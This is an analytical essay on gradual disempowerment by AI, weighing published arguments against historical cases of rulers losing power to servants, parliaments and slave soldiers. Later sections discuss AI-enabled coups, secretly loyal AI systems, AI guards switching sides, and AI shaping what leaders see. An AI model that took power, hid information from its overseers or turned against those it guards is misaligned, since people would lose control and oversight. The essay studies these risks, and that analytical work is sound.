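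Davidson replies, without claiming to settle the matter, that humans will own the AI systems that make culture and that human audiences will still have the money. He also expects people to learn from each other's mistakes. If AI-made entertainment exploits people's weaknesses, he expects its victims to visibly do badly and lose status, while people who choose things that help them flourish gain status and are copied by others, including later generations.

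One critic pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money, so human ownership doesn't guarantee that AI-made culture will be good for anyone. Another, more hopeful commenter suggested that even if groups on humanity's side paid for only 1% of what AI produced, that 1% might be just as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

Copying successful people protects a society from ideas that quickly and visibly harm their holders, but much less from ideas that make people successful now and harm everyone later. Successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity, could be one of the latter. Davidson recognises that it might spread as companies profit from giving AI more control, people adopt beliefs that justify their work, and more of them become willing to risk humanity's future for status. The believers would then be the successful people whom others copy.

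Krueger is most worried by a form of gradual disempowerment in which people come to believe they should hand AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could shift culture towards handing over control, even if humans stay rich. But he doubts the change would be as large as in his story, because culture often changes when older generations die, and that will happen less if people live much longer. A critic replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch. The critic added that the arrival of vast numbers of AI systems could change a culture much as mass immigration does.

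The claim that self-interest is enough has a problem if some power-holders sincerely want AI to replace them, because they won't use their power to stop it. Nobody in this exchange offered data on how many power-holders hold this view.

### Can people wait and see?

Davidson argues that people can postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment. They need to prepare in advance for an AI system or a small group seizing power, because that danger may become obvious only when it's too late to resist. A gradual loss of control gives them time to see what is going wrong. They will understand the problem better than anyone can today, and unless AI is severely misaligned, they will have powerful systems to help solve it. If everyone is losing out, everyone will also have a strong reason to act.

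Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions may be unable to respond by the time power-holders notice they are losing control. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo expects it to get worse when AI systems that favour whatever attracts attention choose what officials see. Each crisis takes money and staff away from prevention. For example, an economist who could forecast the next crisis quits because of constant interruptions. Officials leave more decisions to faster AI systems and gradually lose the ability to question them. Eventually, rebuilding this ability would cost more than any institution thinks it is worth.

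This argument is plausible, but Sahoo's mathematical model adds little support. In the model, an institution's capacity to challenge AI recommendations falls by up to 8% a year, depending on how many decisions it delegates, and by another 9% a year if it doesn't use that capacity. An institution that delegates every decision and never uses the capacity would keep about 16% of it after ten years and 2% after twenty. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 if the decline is faster or slower.

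Sahoo treats every version reaching such a point as evidence that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for regrowth, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, whatever people do. The model therefore assumes that lost capacity can't return, which Davidson would dispute. It also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for an institution that adopts all the proposed reforms.

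Sahoo took the rates of decline from research on outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, including studies of people who rely on AI. The decline therefore has some empirical basis, though none of that research was on a government run by AI.

The only historical test is the American federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted annual spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. Congress may simply have preferred to spend the money on other things, and a smaller budget doesn't show that the government couldn't rebuild what it had lost. Sahoo also gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right for a budget of more than $2 trillion. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget isn't enough to validate the model, and also cites the study of Claude conversations, but that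 study measured effects on individual users and didn't examine institutions.

Even without the model, Sahoo identifies a gap in the case for waiting. People can postpone many remedies until they understand the problem better, but they have to maintain their skills before they need them. Klarna could undo its cuts because it could still hire people who knew the work. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that governments can't divert during a crisis, and wants people to keep making some important decisions themselves so that they stay in practice. The delivery company's board would be doing the same if it studied one plan a year.

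Davidson and Sahoo pay little attention to how the public might react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and his co-authors, along with a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the loss worse. He argues that people who feel threatened will organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

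Jedlička thinks this conflict could come before the most advanced AI does. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that happens because people expect a "technological singularity", a supposed threshold at which AI transforms the world. Their reaction could delay or prevent the technology.

If he's right, leaders will get plenty of warning from angry citizens even if their AI advisers flatter them. This supports Davidson's case for waiting, but it offers little support for Greenblatt's claim that individuals can protect themselves without coordination, because strikes and political movements require people to act together.

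Jedlička supports his critique with social theory and historical comparisons. He doesn't test it, and he says it isn't a complete predictive model. His examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they usually win. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that crushes a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. People who depend on AI companies for their living might also defend them. Kulveit and his co-authors had also considered revolt and expected security forces equipped with AI to contain it.

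Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time, much as those who warn of it describe, until sudden unrest interrupts it. The people who rebelled would then have to run the institutions they had taken back, and they might no longer know how.

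## How have rulers lost power they wanted to keep?

Most kings, sultans and emperors have wanted to stay in charge and usually had the legal right to, but many lost control anyway. Their history tests whether a strong motive and formal power are enough to keep someone in control, though we can't use it to predict how AI will behave.

The most debated example is the English crown. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raised it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He asked how kings who had owned everything and held absolute power could become figureheads with very little freedom to act and a very small share of the country's wealth. He fears that humans will become a similarly "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand. Kulveit makes much the same point with the example of the King and the customs office.

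A commenter replied to Kulveit that there had been nothing subtle about the kings' decline. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed. In France, Louis XVI defied his Assembly and was also executed. In the commenter's account, only after that could Parliament politely ask British kings for the rest of their power, and the kings wisely agreed, to keep their titles, castles and lives.

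### The English crown from 1625 to 1708

The customs duties that Kulveit mentions were part of this fight from the start. For more than a century, Parliament had granted them to each new monarch for life, but in 1625 the House of Commons offered them to Charles I for only one year. He collected them anyway. From 1629 he governed without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him so short of money that he had to call it again. In 1641 Parliament banned him from collecting customs without its consent and abolished the special courts he had used against his opponents.

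Civil war broke out in 1642, and the fighting and the diseases that came with it killed perhaps 3 or 4% of England's population. Parliament won, and in January 1649 its remaining members had the king tried and beheaded. *A pause in time* (Wong, 2021) calls this unprecedented. England then became a republic.

Charles II returned in 1660 with most of his father's formal power. He could choose his ministers, dismiss Parliament and refuse its bills, but he didn't get the special courts back. *Malcolm on the English Revolution Part 2* points out that without one of them, the Court of High Commission, the crown could no longer discipline the clergy, and churchmen who disliked the king's policies began to look to Parliament for support. Even so, Charles ruled without Parliament for the last four years of his reign, helped by rising customs revenue and secret payments from France.

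His brother James II looked even safer. He had an income of about £2 million a year, granted for life, and a growing army. In November 1688 his son-in-law, the Dutch leader William of Orange, landed in the west of England with a smaller force. Some of James's senior officers and his daughter Anne went over to William. James fled to France, and Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, along with a declaration of what English kings could not do.

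Historians disagree about how popular and how violent this revolution was. Steven Pincus thinks it was a popular rejection of James's French-style absolutism rather than an aristocratic coup or a Dutch invasion, according to *1688*, a review of his book in Reviews in History. In *A Proper Revolution?*, Stuttaford says Pincus overstates the bloodshed and that the revolution was mostly restrained, even counting the fighting in Ireland and Scotland. On either account, James lost his throne when people he depended on stopped obeying him and had a foreign army to defect to.

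William and Mary kept much of the crown's formal power, and much of the change that followed happened without rewriting the constitution. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that the change came from a shift in the actual balance of power. Ministries drawn from political parties took over the job of initiating policy from the king's private advisers. William also needed money for his war with France, which cost more than £5 million a year, over twice James II's whole income. Parliament at first granted him customs revenue for only four years, and it has met every year since 1689.

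William still refused several bills. The last monarch to refuse one was Queen Anne, who in March 1708 rejected a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. That decision was already as much her ministers' as hers. They had asked her to refuse the bill because a French fleet was taking her exiled half-brother to Scotland, and they feared the militia might fight for him.

William's bargain with Parliament is the part of this story that best supports Krueger. He gave up some personal control, and in return the state he headed could tax, borrow and fight on a scale that James could not have afforded. A king who insisted on ruling without Parliament would have had to fight Louis XIV, the most powerful king in Europe, with much less money.

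### How much of it took force?

The commenter is right about the decades up to 1690. Neither Charles nor James would have given up his power without facing an army, so for those years the answer to Duvenaud's question about how kings became figureheads involves violence.

The later decline fits Kulveit's account better. In 1760 George III handed the income from the crown's hereditary estates to Parliament in exchange for a fixed £800,000 a year. Nobody was threatening him, and a guaranteed income probably seemed sensible. Kings kept dismissing governments they disliked until 1834, then stopped without anyone having to fight them.

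The commenter would answer that later kings gave up power because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. That is plausible, and if so, force mattered long after the fighting ended. The commenter thinks the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, after which the rest would surrender without bloodshed. That is much closer to the usual story of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

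This is a good objection to treating the kings as proof that rulers can lose power quietly, but it doesn't show that taking power always requires force. Parliament needed an army against Charles I, who saw the threat and resisted it, but not against George III, who accepted an offer. Whether force is needed therefore depends largely on whether the people in charge recognise that a proposal would take away their control.

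The same commenter suggested that some kings and nobles were also sincerely persuaded to give up power after reading the best writers of their day, most of whom were commoners. The court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because nobody who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. The commenter doubts that AI would have the same advantage, since rulers could easily get equally engaging work from AI that took their side.

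Another commenter argued instead that medieval lords had needed a king to settle their disputes, but had less reason to put up with kings once they began to acquire the absolute power they had always claimed. This explanation fits England better than the rest of Europe. In Denmark the king acquired absolute power in 1660, the year Charles II returned to England, and his successors kept it until 1848. The English crown is famous partly because it lost so much power so early, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

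Help from another king did not save the Stuart king James II. Louis XIV sent troops to help him recover his throne through Ireland, but William of Orange defeated them there. Europe's rulers all had an interest in discouraging rebellion, but they were also rivals, and William had invaded England partly to bring it into the war against Louis. James couldn't rely on his own family either. If his daughters had stood by him, William would have had a much weaker claim to the crown.

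### Landowners who got richer and mattered less

Duvenaud thinks the English aristocracy may be an even better example than the monarchy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening, and they mostly knew the entrepreneurs. Yet they largely missed out on an enormous new source of wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

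Britain's landowners certainly declined relative to everyone else, as Millidge also argues. The claim that they became poorer is doubtful, at least for the first hundred years. Farm rents rose steeply during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, and although they fell after the peace, they stayed well above their old level for most of the century. Growing towns needed food and building land, and a landowner with coal under his estate could charge for every ton mined. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880.

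A class can become richer and less important at the same time. If landowners' income doubles while the economy grows eightfold, their share of total income falls to a quarter of what it was.

Duvenaud's claim fits the later period better. Cheap grain from America pushed farm rents down sharply from the late 1870s. The government introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894 and raised it several times, and many families sold land after the First World War. A family that lived off wheat fields could easily have been poorer in 1920 than in 1870, while one that owned part of central London would probably have done very well. So "a little bit poorer" may describe how some landowners ended up, but it doesn't accurately describe how industrialisation affected them as a class.

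Landowners also dominated Parliament, which gave them a way to act together that most declining groups lack. In 1815 they used it to pass a law keeping out cheap foreign grain, but in 1846 a Parliament still full of landowners repealed that law. They could have kept it longer by voting together, but some had money in towns, mines or railways, and others feared unrest if bread stayed expensive. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its right to permanently block laws after the government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote the old ones. By then many more men had the vote, which limited what the aristocracy could do.

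The landowners did quite well for a long time by Greenblatt's test of who gets to spend the profits. They collected their rents and spent them as they pleased, but they gradually lost the ability to decide what the country did.

### When the servants took over

In the next three cases, rulers lost power to people they had appointed or bought, or to families they had married into. This is closer to what people fear from AI than losing to an open enemy, whom a ruler at least knows to be a threat.

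**The Merovingian kings** ruled the Franks, mostly in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. Their chief official, the mayor of the palace, originally managed the royal household. Over time, mayors came to control access to the king, gifts of land and eventually the army. When King Dagobert I died in 639, he left two young sons, and mayors governed for them. Many of the later kings also came to the throne as children and died young.

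One mayor, Grimoald, tried to put his own son on the throne in the 650s, and rival Franks had him killed. In 687 his relative Pippin of Herstal defeated a rival mayor and became the strongest man in the kingdom, but he left the king in place. When the throne fell vacant in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel left it empty. In 751 Charles's son, Pippin the Short, asked the pope whether a man with no power should be called king, and the pope said he should not. Pippin then cut off the last king's long hair and sent him to a monastery, and nobody seems to have fought for him.

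Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, later described the last Merovingians sitting on the throne with long hair and beards, giving ambassadors the replies others had taught them. He was writing for the family that had replaced them, so he had reason to make them look useless. Around 710 a royal court could still rule against a mayor in a dispute about tolls. The kings probably lost their power later and less smoothly than Einhard suggests, but by the 740s they had very little left.

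Earlier Merovingians might have prevented this by staying united. Instead, they divided the kingdom among brothers and fought each other for generations, and each side had to reward the nobles who supported it. The case also casts doubt on Davidson's idea that leaders could sit out the competition in a bunker and leave it to their AI delegates, because the Merovingians' delegates won the wars, kept the gains, and then took the royal title.

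**Japan's emperors** lost power in several stages. From 858 the Fujiwara family governed as regents, marrying their daughters to emperors and then ruling on behalf of the grandsons. In the late eleventh century emperors regained some power by retiring early and governing from behind the scenes, away from the regents. But in 1156 a dispute over the succession split the court, and both sides called in warriors to settle it. Warriors remained involved in politics from then on. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war in the 1180s and got the court's permission to put his own men in charge of policing and collecting dues in the provinces. The court made him shogun, or military commander, in 1192.

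In 1221 a retired emperor, Go-Toba, raised an army against the shogun's government. He lost within about a month and died in exile. By then the shoguns, who governed on the emperor's behalf, had lost power to their own regents. After Yoritomo's death, his wife's family, the Hōjō, ruled for shoguns who were often children. In 1333 the emperor Go-Daigo overthrew the Hōjō with the help of one of their generals, and about three years later the same general drove him out of the capital.

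The court might have kept more of its power if its factions hadn't each brought in soldiers to defeat the other. But no emperor could have prevented this alone, because a faction that refused the warriors' help in 1156 would have lost to the one that accepted it.

**Egypt's sultans** lost power much faster. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his relatives, so he bought about a thousand boys, mostly Turks, and had them trained as elite soldiers who would depend entirely on him. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers, or mamluks, for centuries, and the training was meant to make them loyal. Al-Salih died in 1249 while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His widow and a few officials hid his death and ran the state, and the mamluks helped defeat the French. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived and began giving the senior posts to his own followers, the mamluks murdered him in May 1250. They and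 their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

Overthrowing Sultan Turanshah took very little force, because the people who would normally have protected him killed him. A relative of his who ruled Syria invaded Egypt in 1251, but some of his own slave soldiers changed sides during the battle and he lost. A government that used one copy of an AI model to guard against another copy might likewise find that the guard changes sides.

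### Rulers who took control back

All of these rulers lost power, so their cases are little help in estimating how often rulers lose it. Historians and bloggers have more reason to write about a dynasty that its own guards overthrew than about a king whose officials served him adequately for thirty years. A fair comparison would also need cases in which rulers kept power.

The Ottoman sultans also had slave soldiers, the Janissaries, who grew powerful and hard to command. In 1622 they overthrew and killed Osman II, who seems to have planned to replace them. In 1807 they deposed Selim III, who had built a separate army on European lines. But unlike the slave soldiers in Egypt, they never took the throne, and the Ottoman dynasty lasted until 1922.

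Mahmud II became sultan in 1808 but waited until 1826 to confront the Janissaries. In the meantime, he promoted officers he could trust, strengthened the artillery and won over the religious leaders, many of whom had opposed Selim. He then announced that some of the Janissaries would have to train as a modern force. They rebelled, as he had probably expected. His gunners shelled their barracks, thousands of them died, and he abolished the corps.

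Osman, Selim and Mahmud all wanted to control their army. Mahmud succeeded because he had allies and another armed force, so his victory is better evidence for coordination than for self-interest alone. Winning also left him with a new, barely trained army when Russia attacked in 1828, and he lost that war. But he kept the throne and rebuilt the army, so this looks like the one-time loss that Greenblatt expects rather than the permanent handicap that Krueger fears.

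China's Kangxi emperor kept control by changing where his information came from. He inherited the throne in 1661, aged seven, and four regents governed for him. In 1669 he had the most powerful of them arrested. Later in his reign he asked selected officials to send him secret reports without going through the usual offices. He could then compare one official's account with another's, much as a director might consult several AI advisers from different developers. The system evidently worked well enough for his successors to expand it.

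*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. By that standard, the Ottoman sultans were never permanently disempowered, although for long periods they couldn't command their own guards. In 1807, it would have been difficult to tell that Selim's successors would recover their power.

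| Who held power | Who gained it | Main steps | Force | Could the losers have stopped it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English crown, 1625–1708 | Parliament and party ministers | Disputes over money, civil war, invasion, short-term grants | Heavy until about 1690, then little | Perhaps in 1688, if James's family and officers had stayed loyal |
| English landowners, about 1780–1920 | Industrialists and, later, a wider electorate | New wealth, cheap grain, taxes on estates | Little | They could have slowed it, but many didn't want to |
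| Merovingian kings, 639–751 | Mayors of the palace | Child kings, control of land and army, deposition | Wars among nobles, almost none in 751 | Perhaps, if the royal family had stopped fighting itself |
| Japan's emperors, 858–1221 | Regents, then shoguns | Marriage, regency, warriors at court, civil war | Little at first, heavy from 1156 | Perhaps, if court factions had kept warriors out |
| Egypt's sultans, 1249–1250 | Slave soldiers | Wartime succession, murder of the heir | One murder, then a short war | Doubtful, since the family were rivals |
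| Ottoman sultans, 1622–1826 | Janissaries for long periods, then the sultan again | Revolts, patient alliance-building, abolition | Thousands killed in 1826 | Mahmud did, with the artillery and religious leaders |

In most of these cases the ruler wanted to keep control and had the formal right to, but still lost it, which counts against the view that wanting power is enough to keep it. Greenblatt could reply that none of these rulers had a truthful adviser far cleverer than they were. Good advice might have helped Turanshah, who could have waited before threatening the men guarding him. It would have helped the court factions in 1156 less, because each had good reason to call in warriors if the other did.

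The cases don't support the stronger claim that all humans could lose power. Those who gained it, Parliament, the mayors, the shoguns and the mamluks, were all people who knew what they wanted. Greenblatt would have expected this. People also gained power in the British colonisation of Australia, one of the historical analogies for the risks of superintelligent AI collected in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. Settlers wanted the land, seized it and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible.

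### What if the servant has no ambition?

An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants wouldn't seize power as the mayors and mamluks did. If those servants took over because they were ambitious, delegating to an AI without ambition should be much safer. The analogy would then fail, which would support the sceptics.

Niu (2026) disagrees in *The Chancellor Trap*, arguing from the history of imperial China that an official can control an empire without usurping the throne, as long as he controls what the emperor can check. The emperor keeps the right to decide, but the official chooses which reports reach the emperor and drafts the answers. Niu thinks AI systems that search, rank, summarise and draft could end up in the same position, and that leaders may willingly accept this because they can't handle the work any other way.

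One of Niu's examples is Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second emperor of the Qin dynasty. He brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that nobody dared to contradict him, so the emperor could no longer learn anything that his chancellor wanted to hide. Niu compares this to training AI with human ratings, which can reward a system for agreeing with people when they are wrong.

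In a second example, Tang dynasty emperors began using palace eunuchs as messengers after a great rebellion in the eighth century, because they wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. Delaying a report could make it useless, so they didn't always need to forge anything.

These examples show how a leader can lose touch, but they don't quite show that this can happen without anyone seeking power. Zhao Gao was preparing a revolt, and he later forced the emperor to kill himself. Eunuchs of the late Tang installed and removed emperors. Niu's mechanism could work without such ambition, since a ranking system can bury an important report by accident. The emperor would then be badly informed, and the empire perhaps badly run, but nobody else would necessarily gain the power he lost.

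Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such governments may deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them. They may also have fewer failures. Public records can't separate these explanations, and Niu claims only that the results are consistent with the argument.

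A servant's ambition sometimes alerted the ruler to the danger. Grimoald made a bid for the throne too soon and died for it. Mahmud learned from the Janissaries' revolts whom he had to defeat. An AI system that didn't want anyone's position would give its owners no such warning, and they might hand it one decision after another without ever having a reason to stop.

Unambitious AI could also serve ambitious people. A chief of staff who controls the systems that sort a president's information would be in much the same position as a mayor of the palace, and the systems would obey him. Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of influence that ends in something faster, such as a coup, once people have lost touch with the state and much of the army runs on AI. Egypt roughly followed this pattern, with a murder after years of growing dependence. If ambitious people used obedient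 AI to take power this way, the power would still end up with humans, though with very few of them.

Kulveit worries about systems that learn their aims from an institution. Such a system doesn't want power the way Pippin did, but a director who tried to shrink her company might find it just as obstructive. None of the historical cases tests this properly, because every bureaucracy so far has consisted of people, who could tire of its aims, take a bribe or change sides, as James II's officers did.

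Taking back control should be easier if nobody is fighting to keep it. Mahmud needed 18 years and many cannon, but the owners of an obedient system could tell it to stop. They would still need a replacement. Mahmud could recruit other men, and his army still wasn't ready when he next went to war.

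## What protects everyone else once rulers need fewer people?

Most people hold no office and own little capital, and much of their protection has come from rulers needing them as soldiers, taxpayers and workers. Mahmud II, for example, needed gunners who were willing to shell the Janissaries' barracks before he could abolish the corps. If Greenblatt is right, self-interest will keep some people in control of institutions, but it won't necessarily give those people a reason to look after everyone else.

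### Buying support

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow tried to explain when leaders serve the public. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support she needs to stay in office. The leader of a democracy may need about half the voters, while the head of a junta may need only a few generals. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, the speaker explains that a leader has to give her coalition just enough that its members wouldn't do better under a rival.

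A ruler can pay her supporters with public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everybody, or with private rewards, such as contracts and cash, which go only to those supporters. A simplified model in the University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) lets us work out which is cheaper.

Suppose a country has 1,000 people, all of them in the selectorate, and its government has 500 units to spend. A clean water supply costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to each person, so its total value is ten times its cost. The leader keeps whatever she doesn't spend. A challenger promises to build the water supply and share the other 400 units among his supporters. Nobody knows who they will be, so each person expects 0.4 units from the sharing and 1 from the water, or 1.4 in total. The leader has to match that for every member of her coalition.

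| Size of coalition | Cost with the water supply | Cost with private rewards only | Cheaper choice | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 700, more than she has | Water supply | 200 |
| 200 | 180 | 280 | Water supply | 320 |
| 50 | 120 | 70 | Private rewards | 430 |
| 10 | 104 | 14 | Private rewards | 486 |

The coalition's members get 1.4 units each in every row, so they have no reason to object as the coalition shrinks. People outside it get clean water when the coalition has 200 members and nothing when it has 50. The leader doesn't have to become any greedier or crueller to switch from supplying water to giving each supporter 1 unit. She switches at 100 members, when the two cost the same.

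A large selectorate also makes a small coalition more loyal. If ten people out of 1,000 keep the leader in power, a supporter who helps a challenger win has only a 1% chance of belonging to the next coalition. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* uses this to explain why leaders with many possible supporters can do less for their current ones.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts within Tanzania and found that those with smaller coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers, and fewer public goods, such as access to health care. But they counted road construction as a private good, and another researcher might not. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-estimated the main results of the 2003 book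 and found that the most important ones didn't hold up, because the original method was biased and large coalitions mostly occur in democracies anyway. The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide. So the arithmetic shows why a leader with few supporters might neglect everyone else, but researchers haven't settled how much of the difference between countries it explains.

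AI could directly shrink the coalition a dictator depends on, because she would need fewer generals and police chiefs. An elected leader who still had to win elections would need as many supporters as before, because the voting rules set that number. The danger in a democracy is that the leader would need fewer people to help her ignore an election result.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

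A leader may still respect limits if she expects people to resist together when she breaks them. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), using a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens.

Suppose groups A and B each have 8 units, and the ruler tries to take 3 from B. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance stops the ruler only if both groups take part.

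| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 7, B has 5 |
| A gives in | A has 8, B has 4 | A has 8, B has 5 |

A does better by giving in, whatever B does. B expects this and gives in too. Next year the ruler can take 3 units from A, and B has no reason to help. If she keeps alternating between the two groups, each loses an average of 1.5 units a year. If they had resisted together once, losing 1 unit each, they might have stopped her for good.

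Group A should defend group B against the ruler if it expects B to do the same in return. But the two groups have to agree on what the ruler may not do. If A thinks that taking B's land is good policy, it will see no reason to resist. Weingast argues that constitutions and pacts help by setting these limits in advance, and he uses the English settlement after 1688 as an example. A ruler who expects both groups to react won't exceed the limits. But she can try to break their agreement by giving A some of what she takes from B.

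A slow handover to AI makes this harder because it may never cross an obvious line. Few people would protest if a ministry replaced a tenth of its inspectors with software, and they might not protest the next tenth either. The game also assumes that joint resistance works. If both groups resist and the ruler's machines keep running, each group has lost 1 unit and gained nothing, and a ruler who knows this can ignore their pact.

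### Why elites shared the vote

Most people in western Europe had no vote in 1800. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites gave them the vote to prevent revolution. They argue that elites gave away power instead of just handing out money because the danger of revolt comes and goes, and people wouldn't believe a promise to keep paying after it had passed.

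Suppose workers can threaten a revolt one year in five, and the elite pays them 10 units in those years and nothing in the others, so the workers average 2 units a year. If a revolution would bring them 5 units a year after the damage it causes, they should reject the money and revolt. But if the right to vote would bring them 6 units every year, they should accept it, because they could use their votes to defend the payments in years when they can't threaten a revolt. The elite gives up 6 units a year to avoid losing nearly everything in a revolution.

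Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They think many rich people could gain from a wider franchise even if they had no one to fear. When few people vote, politicians compete by doing favours for small groups, which leaves less money for public goods such as sewers. As more people vote, favours become too expensive and politicians compete on public goods instead. Britain's towns were growing fast and badly needed sanitation, so even people who lost favours could gain overall.

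Both accounts fit part of British history. Riots broke out in Bristol and elsewhere in 1831 after the House of Lords rejected a reform bill, and Parliament widened the franchise the following year. Towns also spent much more on public health as the century went on.

AI would affect the two reasons differently. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows Acemoglu and Robinson and expects the threat of revolt to fade, because strikes would no longer stop production and surveillance would make protest harder. Elites would then have no incentive to fund a basic income and some incentive to undo public education and health care. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. In the workers example, if AI makes revolution hopeless, the elite can refuse the workers both the money and the vote.

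The reason Lizzeri and Persico give might last longer because it doesn't depend on fear. Rich people who breathe the same air as everyone else still want it to be clean. Carvalho expects elites to provide many of these goods privately for themselves, including medical research. They could probably do this with clinics and schools, but would find it much harder to protect only themselves from an epidemic or a war. They would therefore still have a reason to provide a few goods that nobody can enjoy alone, but this reason doesn't extend to giving people an income.

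### Orders that nobody can refuse

The longer version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a government's dependence on soldiers and police limits how it treats its people. It can't antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the groups they come from, because its forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Everyone else can threaten to revolt as a last resort. Automated forces weaken both restraints, and a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

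Carvalho cites early evidence about surveillance from Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who studied local governments in China. They found that officials respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce the unrest. But those governments still need police officers to make arrests.

People who seize power have always needed others to help them or at least not to interfere. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to run the country for a usurper. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group with enough capable AI systems could do without either. The researchers worry about systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty that their developers built in, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

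Large projects have needed many people. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Each of them can resign, object or talk to a journalist. A coup may need far fewer people, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. Hadshar adds that someone could also hack a country's military AI and either disable it or turn it against the government.

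She acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. But that record comes from countries where every plotter had to recruit people, which makes it less reassuring. Armies may also be slow to deploy weapons that need no human operators, but a war or an arms race could make them hurry.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters who used AI instead of people would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep the systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would make it very easy for them to take over and leave no human in power. Hadshar thinks fear of this might put some people off trying.

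### Money that doesn't come from taxpayers

A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a selfish reason to provide clinics and schools. If AI did most of the work, the government's revenue would come from the companies that owned the AI.

Several of these writers compare rulers who need fewer people to the rulers of oil states. A rentier state gets most of its income from selling a resource, so it can ignore its citizens, and the "resource curse" is the idea that this leaves them worse off. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Their citizens have little say in government but many live comfortably, so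 a state that doesn't need people's taxes may still choose to look after them.

The political scientist Michael Ross found support for the political half of the curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

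Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show how oil affects democracy, because the two countries differ in many other ways. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because nothing else in its economy has grown. So they followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil, and tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some tests resource income seemed to make countries more democratic.

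Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in who profited from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry and the money went to them. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that change, but not before. If they are right, oil does little harm until rulers receive the income directly.

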